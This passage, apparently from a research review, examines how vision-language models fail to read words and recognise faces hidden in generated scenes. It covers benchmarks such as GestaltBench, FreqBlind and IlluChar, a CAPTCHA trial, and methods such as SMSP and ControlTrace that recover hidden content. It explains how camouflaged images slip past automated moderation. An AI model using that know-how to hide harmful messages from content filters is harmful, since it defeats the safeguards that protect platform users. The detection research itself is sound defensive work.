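The annotators judged about a quarter of the illusory faces to be human-like. On the other 3,408, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" 56.1% of the time and Qwen2-VL 50.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that these models classify faces as human by default. One reason may be that web captions mostly use "face" for people.

The comparison with people is indirect, because the annotators labelled the original photographs and didn't take the models' test. "Human" can also be a reasonable answer for an outlet with two eyes and a mouth, if one takes the question to mean which kind of face it most resembles. The annotators put 1,338 of the faces in the category "other", and some people might have sorted these differently. These objections don't apply to the plain patches, because they contain nothing to interpret.

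Hamilton and colleagues collected the pictures by searching for terms such as "accidental faces", and kept those in which annotators could mark a face. The collection therefore can't show how often people miss illusory faces or see ones that others don't. The models are also small or old, and larger current ones may do much better on the plain patches.

### Paintings, caricatures and blended portraits

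There is little evidence on recognising people in restyled portraits. We found no measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how well VLMs name the people in caricatures, cartoons or paintings, though one may exist. *ArtFace* (2025) addresses the related problem of identifying sitters in historical paintings. It combines a lightly retrained vision-language model with face-recognition networks adapted to paintings, and reports better accuracy than earlier methods. Its results show that painted portraits can preserve enough of a likeness for software to use. But ArtFace is a specialised system that compares faces, so its results don't show whether a general VLM could name the person in a painting.

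A test with paintings would also have to prevent models from using the painter as a clue. Shahgir and colleagues asked models which of four paintings had the same style as a reference painting, counting two works by the same painter as the same style. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 73.0% of the time when it could identify the painters and 37.2% of the time when it couldn't. In a portrait-matching test, a model might pair two Cézannes without comparing the sitters.

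Even less is known about faces blended into scenes, although GestaltBench includes a task with abstract portraits. An experiment on naming could take celebrities whom a model reliably names in clear pictures, hide their portraits in scenes at several conditioning strengths, and add scenes that contain a stranger's face or no face. People who know the same celebrities would also have to take the test, to show at which strengths the faces are still recognisable.

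## GestaltBench: hidden words and abstract portraits in one test

Testing the same models on hidden words and disguised faces makes it easier to judge whether VLMs fail on both for the same reason. In *GestaltBench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to read words hidden in scenes and name the people in stylised portraits, then gave human participants a sample of the same images. The benchmark appeared in November 2026 and takes its name from Gestalt psychology, which studies how people see separate parts as a whole. It has 2,813 test images in twelve groups, called families, and 800 ordinary animal photographs for reference.

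Five of the families test text or faces in ways that bear directly on camouflage:

| Family | Images | Different targets | How the makers obtained the images | Candidates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words | 394 | 20 English words | ControlNet scenes | 98.5% |
| Hidden phrases | 114 | 114 English phrases | ControlNet scenes | 100% |
| Portraits | 328 | 249 public figures | Stylised, abstract or distorted portraits from the web | 100% |
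| Text with parts removed | 105 | 102 Chinese phrases | A program covers or cuts off some strokes | 100% |
| Mirrored text | 214 | 107 Chinese phrases, 107 English sentences | A program flips the image | 100% |

The other seven families contain animals, colour-blindness plates, Chinese idioms fused into a single character, and phrases split between some letters and their shadow.

Pu and colleagues generated 20 pictures for each hidden word, such as *Hope*, *Joy* and *Trust*, but only one for each phrase, such as *Hold on*. They don't give the conditioning strength for either group, so it isn't clear how visible the letters are or whether the words and phrases are equally well hidden.

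People screened the candidate pictures and removed those whose targets they couldn't recognise. This favours people in a later comparison with models, because pictures that only models can't read stay in the test. The effect on these five families should be small, since the screening removed only six all-black pictures from the hidden words and nothing from the other four families. By contrast, it kept only about 40% of the candidates showing animals drawn in typed characters or black-and-white patches.

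### What counts as a right answer

Before querying any model, Pu and colleagues fixed the answer to each image and, for the portraits only, a list of accepted alternative names and spellings. A program looks for the complete answer in the model's response, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and a partly correct answer gets no credit. For a hidden word, the response must present the word as text, for example in quotation marks or after "spells".

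In one picture, white ornaments on a pink park bench under cherry trees form the word *Faith*. GPT-4o described the bench and said that its decorations spell out "Faith", so it received credit. GLM-5V-Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.AI, described a springtime scene with seven white objects like chess pieces on the bench. This is a fair description of the ornaments, but it doesn't mention the word, so it received no credit.

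This example is probably easier than most because the ornaments stand out from the bench, like the shells and flowers that form the easier words in CamHarmTI. GPT-4o read only 18 of GestaltBench's 394 hidden words.

### How much the question gives away

GLM-5V-Turbo's answer is odd because the model was asked which English word was in the image. It was also told that the elements of the scene form letters at a large scale, and that it should "view the whole image as if from a distance or while squinting". The paper's main text describes the prompts as free of task-specific hints, but the prompts in its appendix all explain how the images work. They reveal about as much as the prompts of Liu and colleagues, which state that the image contains a hidden word. The models therefore failed despite being told to look for letters, and they might do worse in a moderation system that doesn't mention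 letters.

Every prompt ended with a request to describe the image in detail, which may have led some models to describe the scene without answering the question. To check whether the wording mattered, Pu and colleagues gave three models the same 60 questions that two of the human participants had answered. GLM-5V-Turbo scored 28.33%, Qwen3.7-Plus 30.00% and GPT-5.5 18.33%, all within three points of their scores on the full benchmark. The two people scored 66.67%, so the wording probably explains little of the gap between the models and people.

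### The scores

The models averaged 18.68% across the twelve families, and the best, GLM-5V-Turbo, reached 29.69%. Seven people averaged 66.43% on their sample. The models averaged 78.39% on the ordinary animal photographs, which the people didn't see. Each family counts equally towards the overall average, and more than a third of the models' 18.68% comes from one family, the animals in black-and-white patches.

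The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the five text and portrait families, with the average for all twelve in the last column.

| Model | Hidden words | Hidden phrases | Portraits | Parts removed | Mirrored text | All twelve families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.57 | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 50.00 | 21.55 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.31 | 11.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 50.00 | 22.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.03 | 0.88 | 3.96 | 0.95 | 49.07 | 15.57 |
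| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.35 | 16.67 | 4.27 | 40.95 | 34.11 | 19.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.11 | 15.79 | 4.88 | 60.00 | 0.00 | 17.92 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.38 | 14.04 | 7.93 | 78.10 | 0.93 | 21.93 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 4.57 | 5.26 | 6.10 | 74.29 | 50.70 | 27.28 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 4.31 | 2.63 | 7.01 | 60.00 | 78.50 | 29.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.30 | 17.54 | 1.22 | 0.00 | 3.74 | 11.91 |
| LLaVA-Next-110B | 4.06 | 17.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.74 |
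| Mistral Large 3 | 1.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.80 | 6.65 |
| People | 82.86 | 88.57 | 57.14 | 62.86 | 37.14 | 66.43 |

Each person answered five questions per family, so each family's human score is based on only 35 answers about ten images. People identified the hidden word in 29 of 35 answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67 to 92%. The interval should probably be wider, because the answers come from the same few people and images. Even so, its lower end is far above the best model's 8.38%.

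The hidden-word scores may also overstate how well the models read. The test has 20 words with about 20 pictures of each, so a model that always answered "Love" would score about 5%, and only the three Gemini models scored higher. The models didn't have the list of words, but *Love*, *Hope* and *Peace* are obvious guesses for an uplifting word in a pretty scene. Results for each word would show whether a model's correct answers come mostly from a few words, but Pu and colleagues don't report them. With so few words, the 394 pictures also measure general reading ability less reliably than pictures of 394 different words would.

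Eight of the eleven models did better on phrases than on words, which is surprising because a phrase has more letters to get right. The language model may be completing familiar phrases from a few legible letters. Smaller letters may also help: a phrase fits more letters into the picture, so each one covers fewer of the patches the encoder processes. Or the phrases may be less well hidden. Publishing the conditioning strengths would help test this last explanation.

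### Why portraits score lowest

Portraits were harder than hidden words or phrases for both the models and people. The models averaged 3.2% on portraits, 4.6% on words and 10.0% on phrases.

A model can score low because it doesn't know a person's name or refuses to give it, as well as because it sees poorly. Pu and colleagues didn't show the models clear photographs of the same people, so readers can't calculate retention, the share of people a model can still name when the picture is stylised. They also didn't count refusals separately. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 named none of the 328 portraits, and a refusal to name real people would explain a score of exactly zero better than poor vision would.

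Four models named nobody in the portraits. The other seven averaged 5.1% on both portraits and hidden words, so the portraits were no harder than the words for models that named anyone. The prompt stated that each picture showed a real, well-known person, but fame varies by country, and the human participants also had to know the people shown. Their score of 57.14% therefore also combines recognising faces with knowing celebrities.

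The hidden words are better evidence of a visual failure than the portraits are. The models scored about 78 points below people on the words, even though a word like *Hope* is in every model's vocabulary and there is no reason for a model to refuse to name it.

### Text that is altered but not hidden

The best models beat people on mirrored text and on text with parts removed, neither of which is hidden in a scene. Mirrored text keeps all its strokes, with sharp edges on a plain background, and a model can fill in missing strokes from its knowledge of common phrases. These results suggest that models struggle with hidden words less because the letters have unusual shapes than because the letters' edges belong to other objects.

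The averages for mirrored text hide a large difference between scripts. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 transcribed all 107 mirrored English sentences and none of the Chinese phrases, for an average of exactly 50%. GLM-5V-Turbo read 101 of the English sentences and 67 of the Chinese phrases. The human score of 37.14% is not broken down by script, so it doesn't show whether people struggled with one or both.

Six models scored below 1% on Chinese text with parts removed. The test doesn't include the same phrases in complete form, so it's unclear whether a model struggled with the missing strokes, the fonts or Chinese itself. The fused Chinese idioms were harder still. Of the 99 that use conventional letterforms, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each read one, and the other models read none. People read 62.86% of those in their sample.

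The animal photographs show that the models can answer a question about a picture, but not that they can read a plainly printed *Faith* or recognise a sitter in a clear photograph. Even for animals, the comparison is loose, because the black-and-white patch pictures come from 306 photographs that passed human screening, while the reference score covers all 800. Six models scored higher on the patch pictures than on the ordinary photographs, and Pu and colleagues suggest that removing texture makes the shape easier to recognise. Comparing scores on the same 306 photographs would show whether removing texture helps.

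All eleven models, from LLaVA-Next to GPT-5.5, had reference scores between 74 and 81% on ordinary photographs of pandas, tigers and other familiar animals. Scores for models of such different ability would normally vary more, so perhaps some photographs are mislabeled or the answer lists omit some acceptable names.

### Newer models that score worse

GPT-5.5 scored lower overall than GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. It recognised 0.93% of animals drawn in typed characters, compared with 44.55% for GPT-5.1. Pu and colleagues conclude that progress in general ability doesn't automatically improve this kind of perception.

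Pu and colleagues limited every response to 1,024 tokens, which may be another cause. Some services count hidden reasoning towards such a limit, so a model that reasons for a long time about a difficult picture could run out of tokens before it answers, yet still do well on easy photographs. That would fit GPT-5.5's 79.88% on the ordinary animals. It might also explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro read no mirrored text, although it got 60% of the phrases with missing strokes. The paper doesn't report how many responses came back empty or incomplete, so this is only a guess. Running GPT-5.5 again with a higher limit would test it.

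### A trial of hidden images as a CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a task that a website sets to tell people from automated programs. Pu and colleagues built a small one from new pictures in four of their families. Each challenge shows a 3 by 3 grid of pictures and names a target, such as a zebra. The user must select exactly the pictures that contain it, usually two to four. Seven people and three models attempted 16 challenges, four from each family. The table shows the percentage of challenges they solved.

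| Family | People | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden words | 96.43 | 0.00 |
| Animals in typed characters | 78.57 | 0.00 |
| Hidden animals | 32.14 | 0.00 |
| Animals in black-and-white patches | 57.14 | 83.33 |
| All 16 challenges | 66.07 | 20.83 |

GLM-5V-Turbo and Qwen3.7-Plus solved four challenges each and GPT-5.5 solved two, all with black-and-white patches. The grid format therefore did not cause the first two models' failures elsewhere. This check is useful because models can fail a CAPTCHA for reasons other than camouflage. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of a powerful Claude model that was asked to find the odd one out among ordinary shapes and kept re-examining the pictures until the challenge expired.

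Pu and colleagues also scored the individual pictures with F1, which combines the share of correct pictures that a participant selected with the share of selections that were correct. People scored 0.902, and the models scored between 0.405 and 0.484. The models did no better than if they had selected all nine pictures every time, which would give about 0.5.

The trial is good evidence that people can find a named word in such pictures much more often than these three models can. It is too small to show that the CAPTCHA would be secure. The models failed all 12 of their attempts at hidden words (three models with four challenges each), but a program with a true success rate $p$ would fail 12 independent attempts with probability $(1-p)^{12}$. Setting this to 5% gives

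$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 22\%$$

so a success rate as high as 22% is still compatible with the result. At that rate, a program allowed three tries would get through about half the time.

An attacker would also adapt, but the trial gave the models no blurred copies and no training on hidden words. Training had greatly improved models' reading in CamHarmTI. Pu and colleagues say they still need to test adaptive attacks and accessibility. People failed a third of the challenges across all four families, so only the hidden words look practical for real users for now.

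### Camouflage tests of more recent models

GestaltBench doesn't cover Claude models or GPT-6. The test by Peng and colleagues on images from a moderation system includes Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, and its breakdown of failures shows that the three go wrong in different ways. These are the numbers of images, out of 1,076, on which each model scored zero:

| Model | Wrong text | Empty answer | Response that it can't read the text or view the image | Other | Total |
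|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 307 | 437 | 0 | 0 | 744 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 371 | 445 | 0 | 0 | 816 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 365 | 19 | 561 | 2 | 947 |

In more than half of its failures, GPT-6 Astra responded that it couldn't read the text or view the image. These responses could reflect caution or a technical problem as well as poor vision, so its low similarity score is hard to compare with the other models' scores. It did read some of the hidden strings from Illusory VQA, where blurring the images lowered its word error rate from 119.6% to 65.3%. On the same filtered images, the error rate was 70.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83.5% for Claude Opus 5.

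Shrinking the moderation images to 40 by 40 pixels raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 18.2 to 44.9 but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 22.3 to 11.1. Shrinking them to an eighth of their width and height raised Gemini's score less, to 27.9, and left Claude's almost unchanged.

Peng and colleagues also report a human score for HC-Bench's hidden text, which the benchmark lacked. Two people, who were allowed to squint, averaged 35.7% of the 56 texts. At full size, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read 5.4%, and GPT-6 Astra read 1.8%. The models still do worse than people, but people also find much of the text hard to read. On shrunken copies, Gemini 3.1 Pro read 33.9%, close to the human score.

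No one appears to have published a still-image camouflage test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Mixfont's *Ghost Font* demonstrates a related trick on an earlier Claude Fable model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it hides the message in video. Both models read a decoy message and missed the real one until Mixfont described the exact technique to look for. Because Mixfont selected its own examples, they show that this failure is possible but not how often it happens.

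## FreqBlind: conditioning strength and the methods that recover hidden content

GestaltBench's scores don't show how faint a word has to be before a model misses it. FreqBlind, a benchmark from September 2026, hides the same targets at three strengths. Liu and colleagues built it to compare four ways of making hidden content readable: shrinking the picture, filtering it at several scales, asking about seven altered versions of it, and redrawing the control image with a small trained network.

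### What a model reads without help

The targets are 50 outlines of animals and objects and 50 four-letter strings. Half of the strings are English words, and half are pronounceable invented words. Liu and colleagues hid each target in 20 scenes at strengths of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, which gives 6,000 pictures. They used the same generator and ControlNet that produced CamHarmTI's composed words. Their prompt was the pointed question from their HC-Bench re-run, so it specified whether to look for a word or for an animal or object.

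Without any repair, Qwen2.5-VL-7B read 0.1% of the strings (one picture out of 1,000) at conditioning strength 1.0, 0.7% at 1.5 and 6.9% at 2.0. At the same strengths, it named 1.1%, 5.5% and 12.3% of the outlines.

Some failures have nothing to do with camouflage. When Liu and colleagues showed the model the plain control images, it named 78% of the outlines and read 80% of the strings. Many of the reading errors may occur because the strings are invented, and a model can easily "correct" an unfamiliar string to a real word.

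Liu and colleagues report no human scores, so it is unknown whether people can read the pictures with the weakest conditioning. They may not be able to, since two people read only 35.7% of the hidden text in HC-Bench, which uses strengths of 1.2 to 1.4. However, some of that text is Chinese, and the two benchmarks may use different ControlNets. Without a test on people, the scores at 1.0 measure how much a method can extract from the pixels but not how far models fall short of human vision.

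### Shrinking the picture

In the simplest repair, Liu and colleagues shrank each picture from 512 to 40 pixels across and told the model it was looking at a low-resolution overall view. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then read 9.1% of the strings at strength 1.0, 68.8% at 1.5 and 82.9% at 2.0. Its accuracy on outlines improved much less, to 2.8%, 18.1% and 37.4%. A picture 40 pixels wide can still show four thick letters, but it may lose the ears or legs that distinguish one animal from another.

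Liu and colleagues also made 3,000 outline pictures at the conditioning strengths used in HC-Bench. Shrinking these pictures gave scores of 9.4 to 18.2%, compared with the 91 to 100% originally published for HC-Bench.

### SMSP: several blurs at once

One fixed size can't suit every target, because a blur that reveals a huge letter will erase a small one. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, proposed giving the model several views together. SMSP stands for Strategy of Multi-Scale Perception, and it works like this:

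1. A Fourier transform splits the picture into patterns of different spatial frequency.
2. A filter deletes every pattern above a cut-off and turns the rest back into a picture.
3. The software shrinks this blurred picture and pastes it in the middle of a white canvas as large as the original.
4. It repeats these steps with three settings, then sends the model the original and the three new views in one request.

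The settings form a geometric series:

$$\lambda_i=\lambda_1\left(\frac{\lambda_K}{\lambda_1}\right)^{\frac{i-1}{K-1}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of filtered views, normally three, and $\lambda_i$ is the cut-off for view $i$ as a fraction of half the picture's shorter side, ranging from 0.012 to 0.05. On a picture 1,000 pixels across, the three views keep patterns that repeat up to about 6, 12 and 25 times across it. The shrunken pictures follow the same kind of series, at 10, 20 and 40% of the original width. In the shopping street picture that hides the word SUN, the letter strokes repeat about seven times across the picture, so the strongest filter would smear them together, while the other two would keep them and remove the brickwork.

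Tu and colleagues tested SMSP on their own benchmark, IlluChar, which hides digits, English letters and Chinese characters. About 1,050 of its pictures are ControlNet scenes. Another 2,560 hide the characters in textures drawn by a program, such as stripes, dots or random noise. The program uses slightly different settings inside the character. The table gives the percentage each model read.

| Model | Plain characters | Scenes | Scenes, SMSP | Textures | Textures, SMSP |
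|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.2 | 3.8 | 77.2 | 16.7 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97.7 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 20.0 | 88.6 |
| GLM-4.5V | 95.3 | 4.9 | 69.8 | 28.5 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1 | 3.3 | 50.2 | 9.3 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 5.2 | 56.6 | 25.8 | 73.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5 | 3.5 | 41.9 | 1.2 | 58.6 |
| People | – | 99.0 | – | 99.5 | – |

Tu and colleagues' main result, a rise from 13.0 to 84.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, averages over texture and scene backgrounds. About 70% of the pictures use textures, so the gain on scenes, from 3.8 to 77.2%, is a better guide to performance on ControlNet camouflage. Two earlier filters, from Illusory VQA and Hateful Illusion, raised the same model's score on scenes to 44.8 and 39.6%. Asking the model to imagine squinting or stepping back left the score at 3.9%.

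The human scores come from ten people who had no time limit and who all squinted or moved away from the screen. When each picture appeared for only one second, they read 60.0% correctly. Tu and colleagues conclude that people need to adjust how they view the pictures. That is likely, but confirming it would also require showing plain characters for one second, since some people may have had too little time to read a complicated Chinese character. Tu and colleagues had also removed 5.5% of their pictures because the generator had destroyed the characters, which makes a human score near 100% less surprising.

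### Does the letter's size matter, or only the blur?

Shrinking an image can help by blurring it, reducing the number of image tokens or making the letters smaller, and the HC-Bench experiments didn't fully separate these effects. SMSP's white border keeps the canvas size constant, which fixes the number of tokens per view, so Tu and colleagues could change the letter's size without the usual loss of tokens.

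With both blurring and shrinking, Qwen3-VL-8B read 77.2% of the large characters, those at least 600 pixels across. It read 42.8% with the blur but no shrinking, and 31.8% with shrinking but no separate blur. The model evidently reads very large characters better when they are blurred and also cover fewer patches. For medium and small characters, leaving out either step lowered accuracy by at most eight percentage points.

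The unaided scores show the same pattern. On textures, Qwen3-VL-8B read 0.6% of large characters, 11.4% of medium ones and 48.7% of small ones. This comparison is less controlled, because the large set seems to contain all the single characters in the collection, including 170 Chinese ones, while the smaller sets include words and strings of digits. But the model read 87.1% of the large characters in plain form, so the difference in content can explain only a small part of the drop.

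Tu and colleagues also measured how input tokens and processing time grow with the number of views. They report 1,023 tokens and 1.08 seconds for the original picture, and 2,949 tokens and 1.43 seconds for SMSP. Each extra picture adds 963 tokens, so 2,949 tokens corresponds to three pictures, but SMSP sends four. The correct figures for SMSP are probably closer to the next entry in their table, 3,912 tokens and 1.77 seconds.

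With the original picture included, SMSP changed Qwen3-VL-8B's scores on three general visual question answering tests by at most three points. Without it, the model's score on one of those tests, SimpleVQA, fell from 47.5% to 5.0%.

### Adaptive view retrieval: seven views and a library

Chen and Soydaner vary the type of view as well as its scale. Besides the original, their program makes a version with stronger contrast, an edge map with small gaps closed, a black-and-white mask, its negative, a version that shows only the masked area in its original colours, and a heavily blurred copy.

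Their full method, adaptive view retrieval, doesn't ask a VLM to read anything. It compares the picture with a library of known messages, such as slurs and hate symbols. The program makes the same seven views of every library entry, and an unchanged CLIP encoder followed by small trained networks turns each view into a list of numbers. A further network, the gate, looks at the picture and decides how much each view should count. The match with message $j$ is

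$$S_j(x)=\tau\sum_{k=1}^{7}\alpha_k(x)\,\langle z_x^{(k)},z_j^{(k)}\rangle$$

where $z_x^{(k)}$ and $z_j^{(k)}$ represent view $k$ of the picture and of the message, the angle brackets measure their similarity, $\alpha_k(x)$ is the weight from the gate, and $\tau$ is a scaling factor. The message with the highest score is the best match. A separate output decides whether the picture is harmful.

On Hateful Illusion, the gate gave most weight to the blurred copy for slurs, and more weight to the masks for clearly visible symbols. Learning these weights helped less than adding the views. A version trained on the original picture alone reached 79.5% balanced accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the views with equal weights and 93.2% for the full method.

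Chen and Soydaner report 58 errors on 1,170 test images, but that total probably combines their three training runs, since a 15% share of Hateful Illusion would be fewer than 300 images. They kept all images of a given message in the same part of the data, so each run would have tested only about ten messages and one or two digits. The method accepted 90.6% of the harmless test images, but these all hide digits, so that rate is a weak guide to false alarms on other content.

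Chen and Soydaner also retrained all of CLIP with this method on the digits, clothing and animals of Illusory VQA. It scored 96.0% on digits, 85.5% on clothing and 97.6% on animals, compared with 96.7%, 74.6% and 93.0% for people. They write that it exceeded human performance on all three sets, but it scored slightly below people on digits.

A library is no use for words it doesn't contain, so Liu and colleagues used only the seven views for FreqBlind and took the VLM's most common answer, as they had on HC-Bench.

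### ControlTrace: redrawing the control image

Filters have to remove the scene without removing the target, and the right balance differs from picture to picture. Liu and colleagues instead trained a network to redraw the control image. They had kept the control image for every training picture, so they could give the network many scenes that hid the same shape and reward it for drawing only the shape.

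The network is a U-Net with 8.4 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the VLM that reads its drawings. It shrinks the picture in several stages to capture the overall layout, then enlarges the result, using detail from the earlier stages to put the edges in the right place. Liu and colleagues paired 12,000 pictures with their control images, simple icons all hidden at strength 1.0. They trained the network on 9,600 pairs and kept the rest for checking it. None of the icons or scene prompts appears in FreqBlind.

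Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{grad}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{edge}}$$

The reconstruction error compares the drawing $\hat g$ with the true control image $c$ over all $N$ pixels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=\frac{\|\hat g-c\|_1}{N}+\big(1-\cos(\hat g,c)\big)$$

The first part adds up the differences in brightness, ignoring their signs, and divides the total by the number of pixels. The second part uses the cosine of the angle between the two images, each treated as a list of $N$ numbers. It is zero when their bright and dark areas form the same pattern, even if one image is dimmer overall. The gradient error compares how sharply brightness changes at each point, which $E$ measures:

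$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{grad}}=\frac{\|E(\hat g)-E(c)\|_1}{N}$$

This discourages blurry outlines. For the edge error, the network makes a second output that gives each pixel a probability $p_i$ of lying on an edge. The label $b_i$ is 1 for a true edge and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edge}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[b_i\log p_i+(1-b_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

After training, the software discards the edge output and gives the VLM only the drawing.

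The network's training target mattered most. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 45.4% of the weakest outlines when Liu and colleagues trained the network to produce the control image, but only 13.3% when they trained the same network to produce a more strongly conditioned version of the scene. Leaving out the gradient error lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, and leaving out the edge error lowered it by only 0.3.

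### Which repair works at which strength

These are the percentages of targets that Qwen2.5-VL-7B named with each repair.

| Method | Outlines, 1.0 | Outlines, 1.5 | Outlines, 2.0 | Outlines, all | Strings, 1.0 | Strings, 1.5 | Strings, 2.0 | Strings, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1.1 | 5.5 | 12.3 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Shrinking to 40 pixels | 2.8 | 18.1 | 37.4 | 19.4 | 9.1 | 68.8 | 82.9 | 53.6 |
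| SMSP | 12.7 | 40.1 | 47.2 | 33.3 | 17.6 | 80.2 | 92.3 | 63.4 |
| Seven views, most common answer | 2.9 | 18.5 | 36.7 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 17.1 | 51.4 | 23.0 |
| ControlTrace | 45.4 | 65.6 | 69.6 | 60.2 | 28.3 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 61.6 |

ControlTrace does much better than the other methods on outlines, especially the weakest ones. On strings, it leads only at strength 1.0, and its difference from SMSP across all strengths is within the margin of error.

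The seven views did badly because of the vote. At least one view led to the right answer for 45.1% of the outlines and 43.0% of the strings, but the most common answer was right only about half as often. For outlines, the winning answer was the same as the answer to the original picture in 58.8% of cases. In many pictures, the useful views probably led to different answers, while the views that still showed the scene led to the same wrong one.

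ControlTrace's 81.5% on strongly conditioned strings is close to the 80% that the same model scored on plain control images, so the model's reading ability may partly limit the result. The drawings also lose some detail, since InternVL3-8B read 94% of the plain strings but only 80.3% of ControlTrace's drawings at strength 2.0. SMSP's 92.3% is higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the plain images, perhaps because the model gets four chances to read each letter.

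A picture can also be easier to read without being closer to the original. SMSP's views of the strings differ more from the control image, pixel by pixel, than an all-black picture does.

Liu and colleagues chose ControlTrace's final configuration partly by its score on FreqBlind, which may have inflated its result in the comparison. Their version of SMSP keeps the cut-offs and view sizes that the published version uses on pictures 1,000 pixels across, although FreqBlind's pictures are only 512 pixels across. This probably favours SMSP, because applying the published ratios would have roughly halved both settings, and the stronger blur would probably have damaged four-letter strings.

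A single Gaussian blur did almost as well as SMSP on FreqBlind, scoring 34.8% on outlines and 59.8% on strings. On IlluChar's scenes, however, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 24.7% with a Gaussian blur and 77.2% with SMSP. FreqBlind's strings are all similar in size, so one well-chosen blur can suit nearly all of them, whereas IlluChar's characters range from under 150 to over 600 pixels. IlluChar is closer to the situation where the size of a hidden message is unknown.

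ControlTrace kept its overall lead on outlines with three other open models as readers, and it beat SMSP by 15 to 39 points on the weakest outlines. On strings, SMSP scored 9 points higher than ControlTrace with InternVL3-8B but 11 points lower with both Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

### Real words and their anagrams

A model that reads only three letters of the hidden word FROG can still guess the fourth. To measure how much such guessing helps, Liu and colleagues scrambled each of the 25 real words into an anagram (FROG might become GORF, for example) and generated 1,500 new pictures in the same font. Average accuracy across the three conditioning strengths fell by 34.8 points with shrinking, 31.8 with ControlTrace, 24.3 with the seven-view vote and 23.2 with SMSP.

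With the vote, the score dropped from 33.8 to 9.5%, so the model lost nearly three quarters of its correct answers when the letters no longer formed a word. It may not have guessed all of these, because moving the letters also changes their overall shape and how each one falls on the scene. The model might also misread GORF in plain print, and testing the anagrams without camouflage would show how often it does.

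Scores on common words overstate how well a model reads hidden letters, because the model also relies on its vocabulary. People do the same, so this isn't a fault in itself, but a moderation system that finds familiar slurs could still miss a web address, an invitation code or a deliberately misspelt insult.

### Reports of things that aren't there

Liu and colleagues also tested the repairs on pictures with no hidden target. The prompt still stated that the picture contained a hidden animal or object, but it allowed the answer "none". The first two rows of the table are for outlines hidden at strength 1.0, and the other rows show the rate of false reports. All values are percentages.

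| Pictures | Shrinking | SMSP | Seven views | ControlTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden outline, correctly named | 0.70 | 3.90 | 0.10 | 36.30 |
| Hidden outline, any object reported | 3.50 | 9.60 | 0.10 | 61.50 |
| Same scenes without a control image | 2.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 3.80 |
| Densely textured scenes | 1.30 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 5.20 |
| Ordinary photographs | 10.54 | 9.04 | 1.45 | 5.28 |
| Scenes that hide stripes, spirals or similar patterns | 2.81 | 1.15 | 0.00 | 2.92 |

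Allowing the model to answer "none" made it much more cautious. With SMSP, its score on the weakest outlines fell from 12.7% to 3.9%. The seven-view vote produced almost no false reports, but only because nearly every answer was "none".

With shrinking, the model reported a hidden object in ordinary photographs three times as often as in pictures that contained one. Photographs often show animals and objects, so the model may have named something in plain view. ControlTrace produced fewer false reports than shrinking or SMSP on photographs, but more on generated scenes. It removes most of the visible scene first, which could explain its advantage on photographs.

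ControlTrace separates pictures with and without hidden outlines far better than the others, but still not well enough to search a large collection. If one photograph in 1,000 hid a weak outline, the model would report something in about 86 ordinary photographs for every real outline it detected. It would also misname about two in five of the real outlines it detected.

### Cost, other generators and deliberate interference

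Running time is unlikely to determine which repair to use. On one A100 graphics processor, reading a picture directly took 139 milliseconds. Shrinking the picture cut this to 84 milliseconds because the model had fewer tokens to process. ControlTrace took 146 milliseconds, SMSP took 374, and asking the seven separate questions took 1,126.

The choice of generator matters much more. Liu and colleagues tested ControlTrace, without retraining it, on outlines from four other combinations of image generator and ControlNet. Scores are percentages averaged over the three strengths.

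| Generator and ControlNet | No repair | SMSP | ControlTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, QR Code Monster (as in training) | 10.2 | 37.6 | 63.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, QR Code Monster | 13.8 | 38.1 | 43.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, QR Pattern | 13.8 | 25.9 | 38.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, QR Code | 10.2 | 30.1 | 27.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, QR Code | 5.2 | 22.6 | 4.8 |

In the last row, ControlTrace did no better than no repair, although the underlying generator was the same as in training. The result was even clearer for strings: at strength 2.0, the model read 77.0% of them with SMSP and 5.0% with ControlTrace. The network must have learned how one particular ControlNet distorts a scene, as well as something more general about hidden shapes. Training on pictures from several ControlNets might fix this, but Liu and colleagues haven't tried it. A platform rarely knows which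 software made an upload, so for now SMSP is the safer choice for words.

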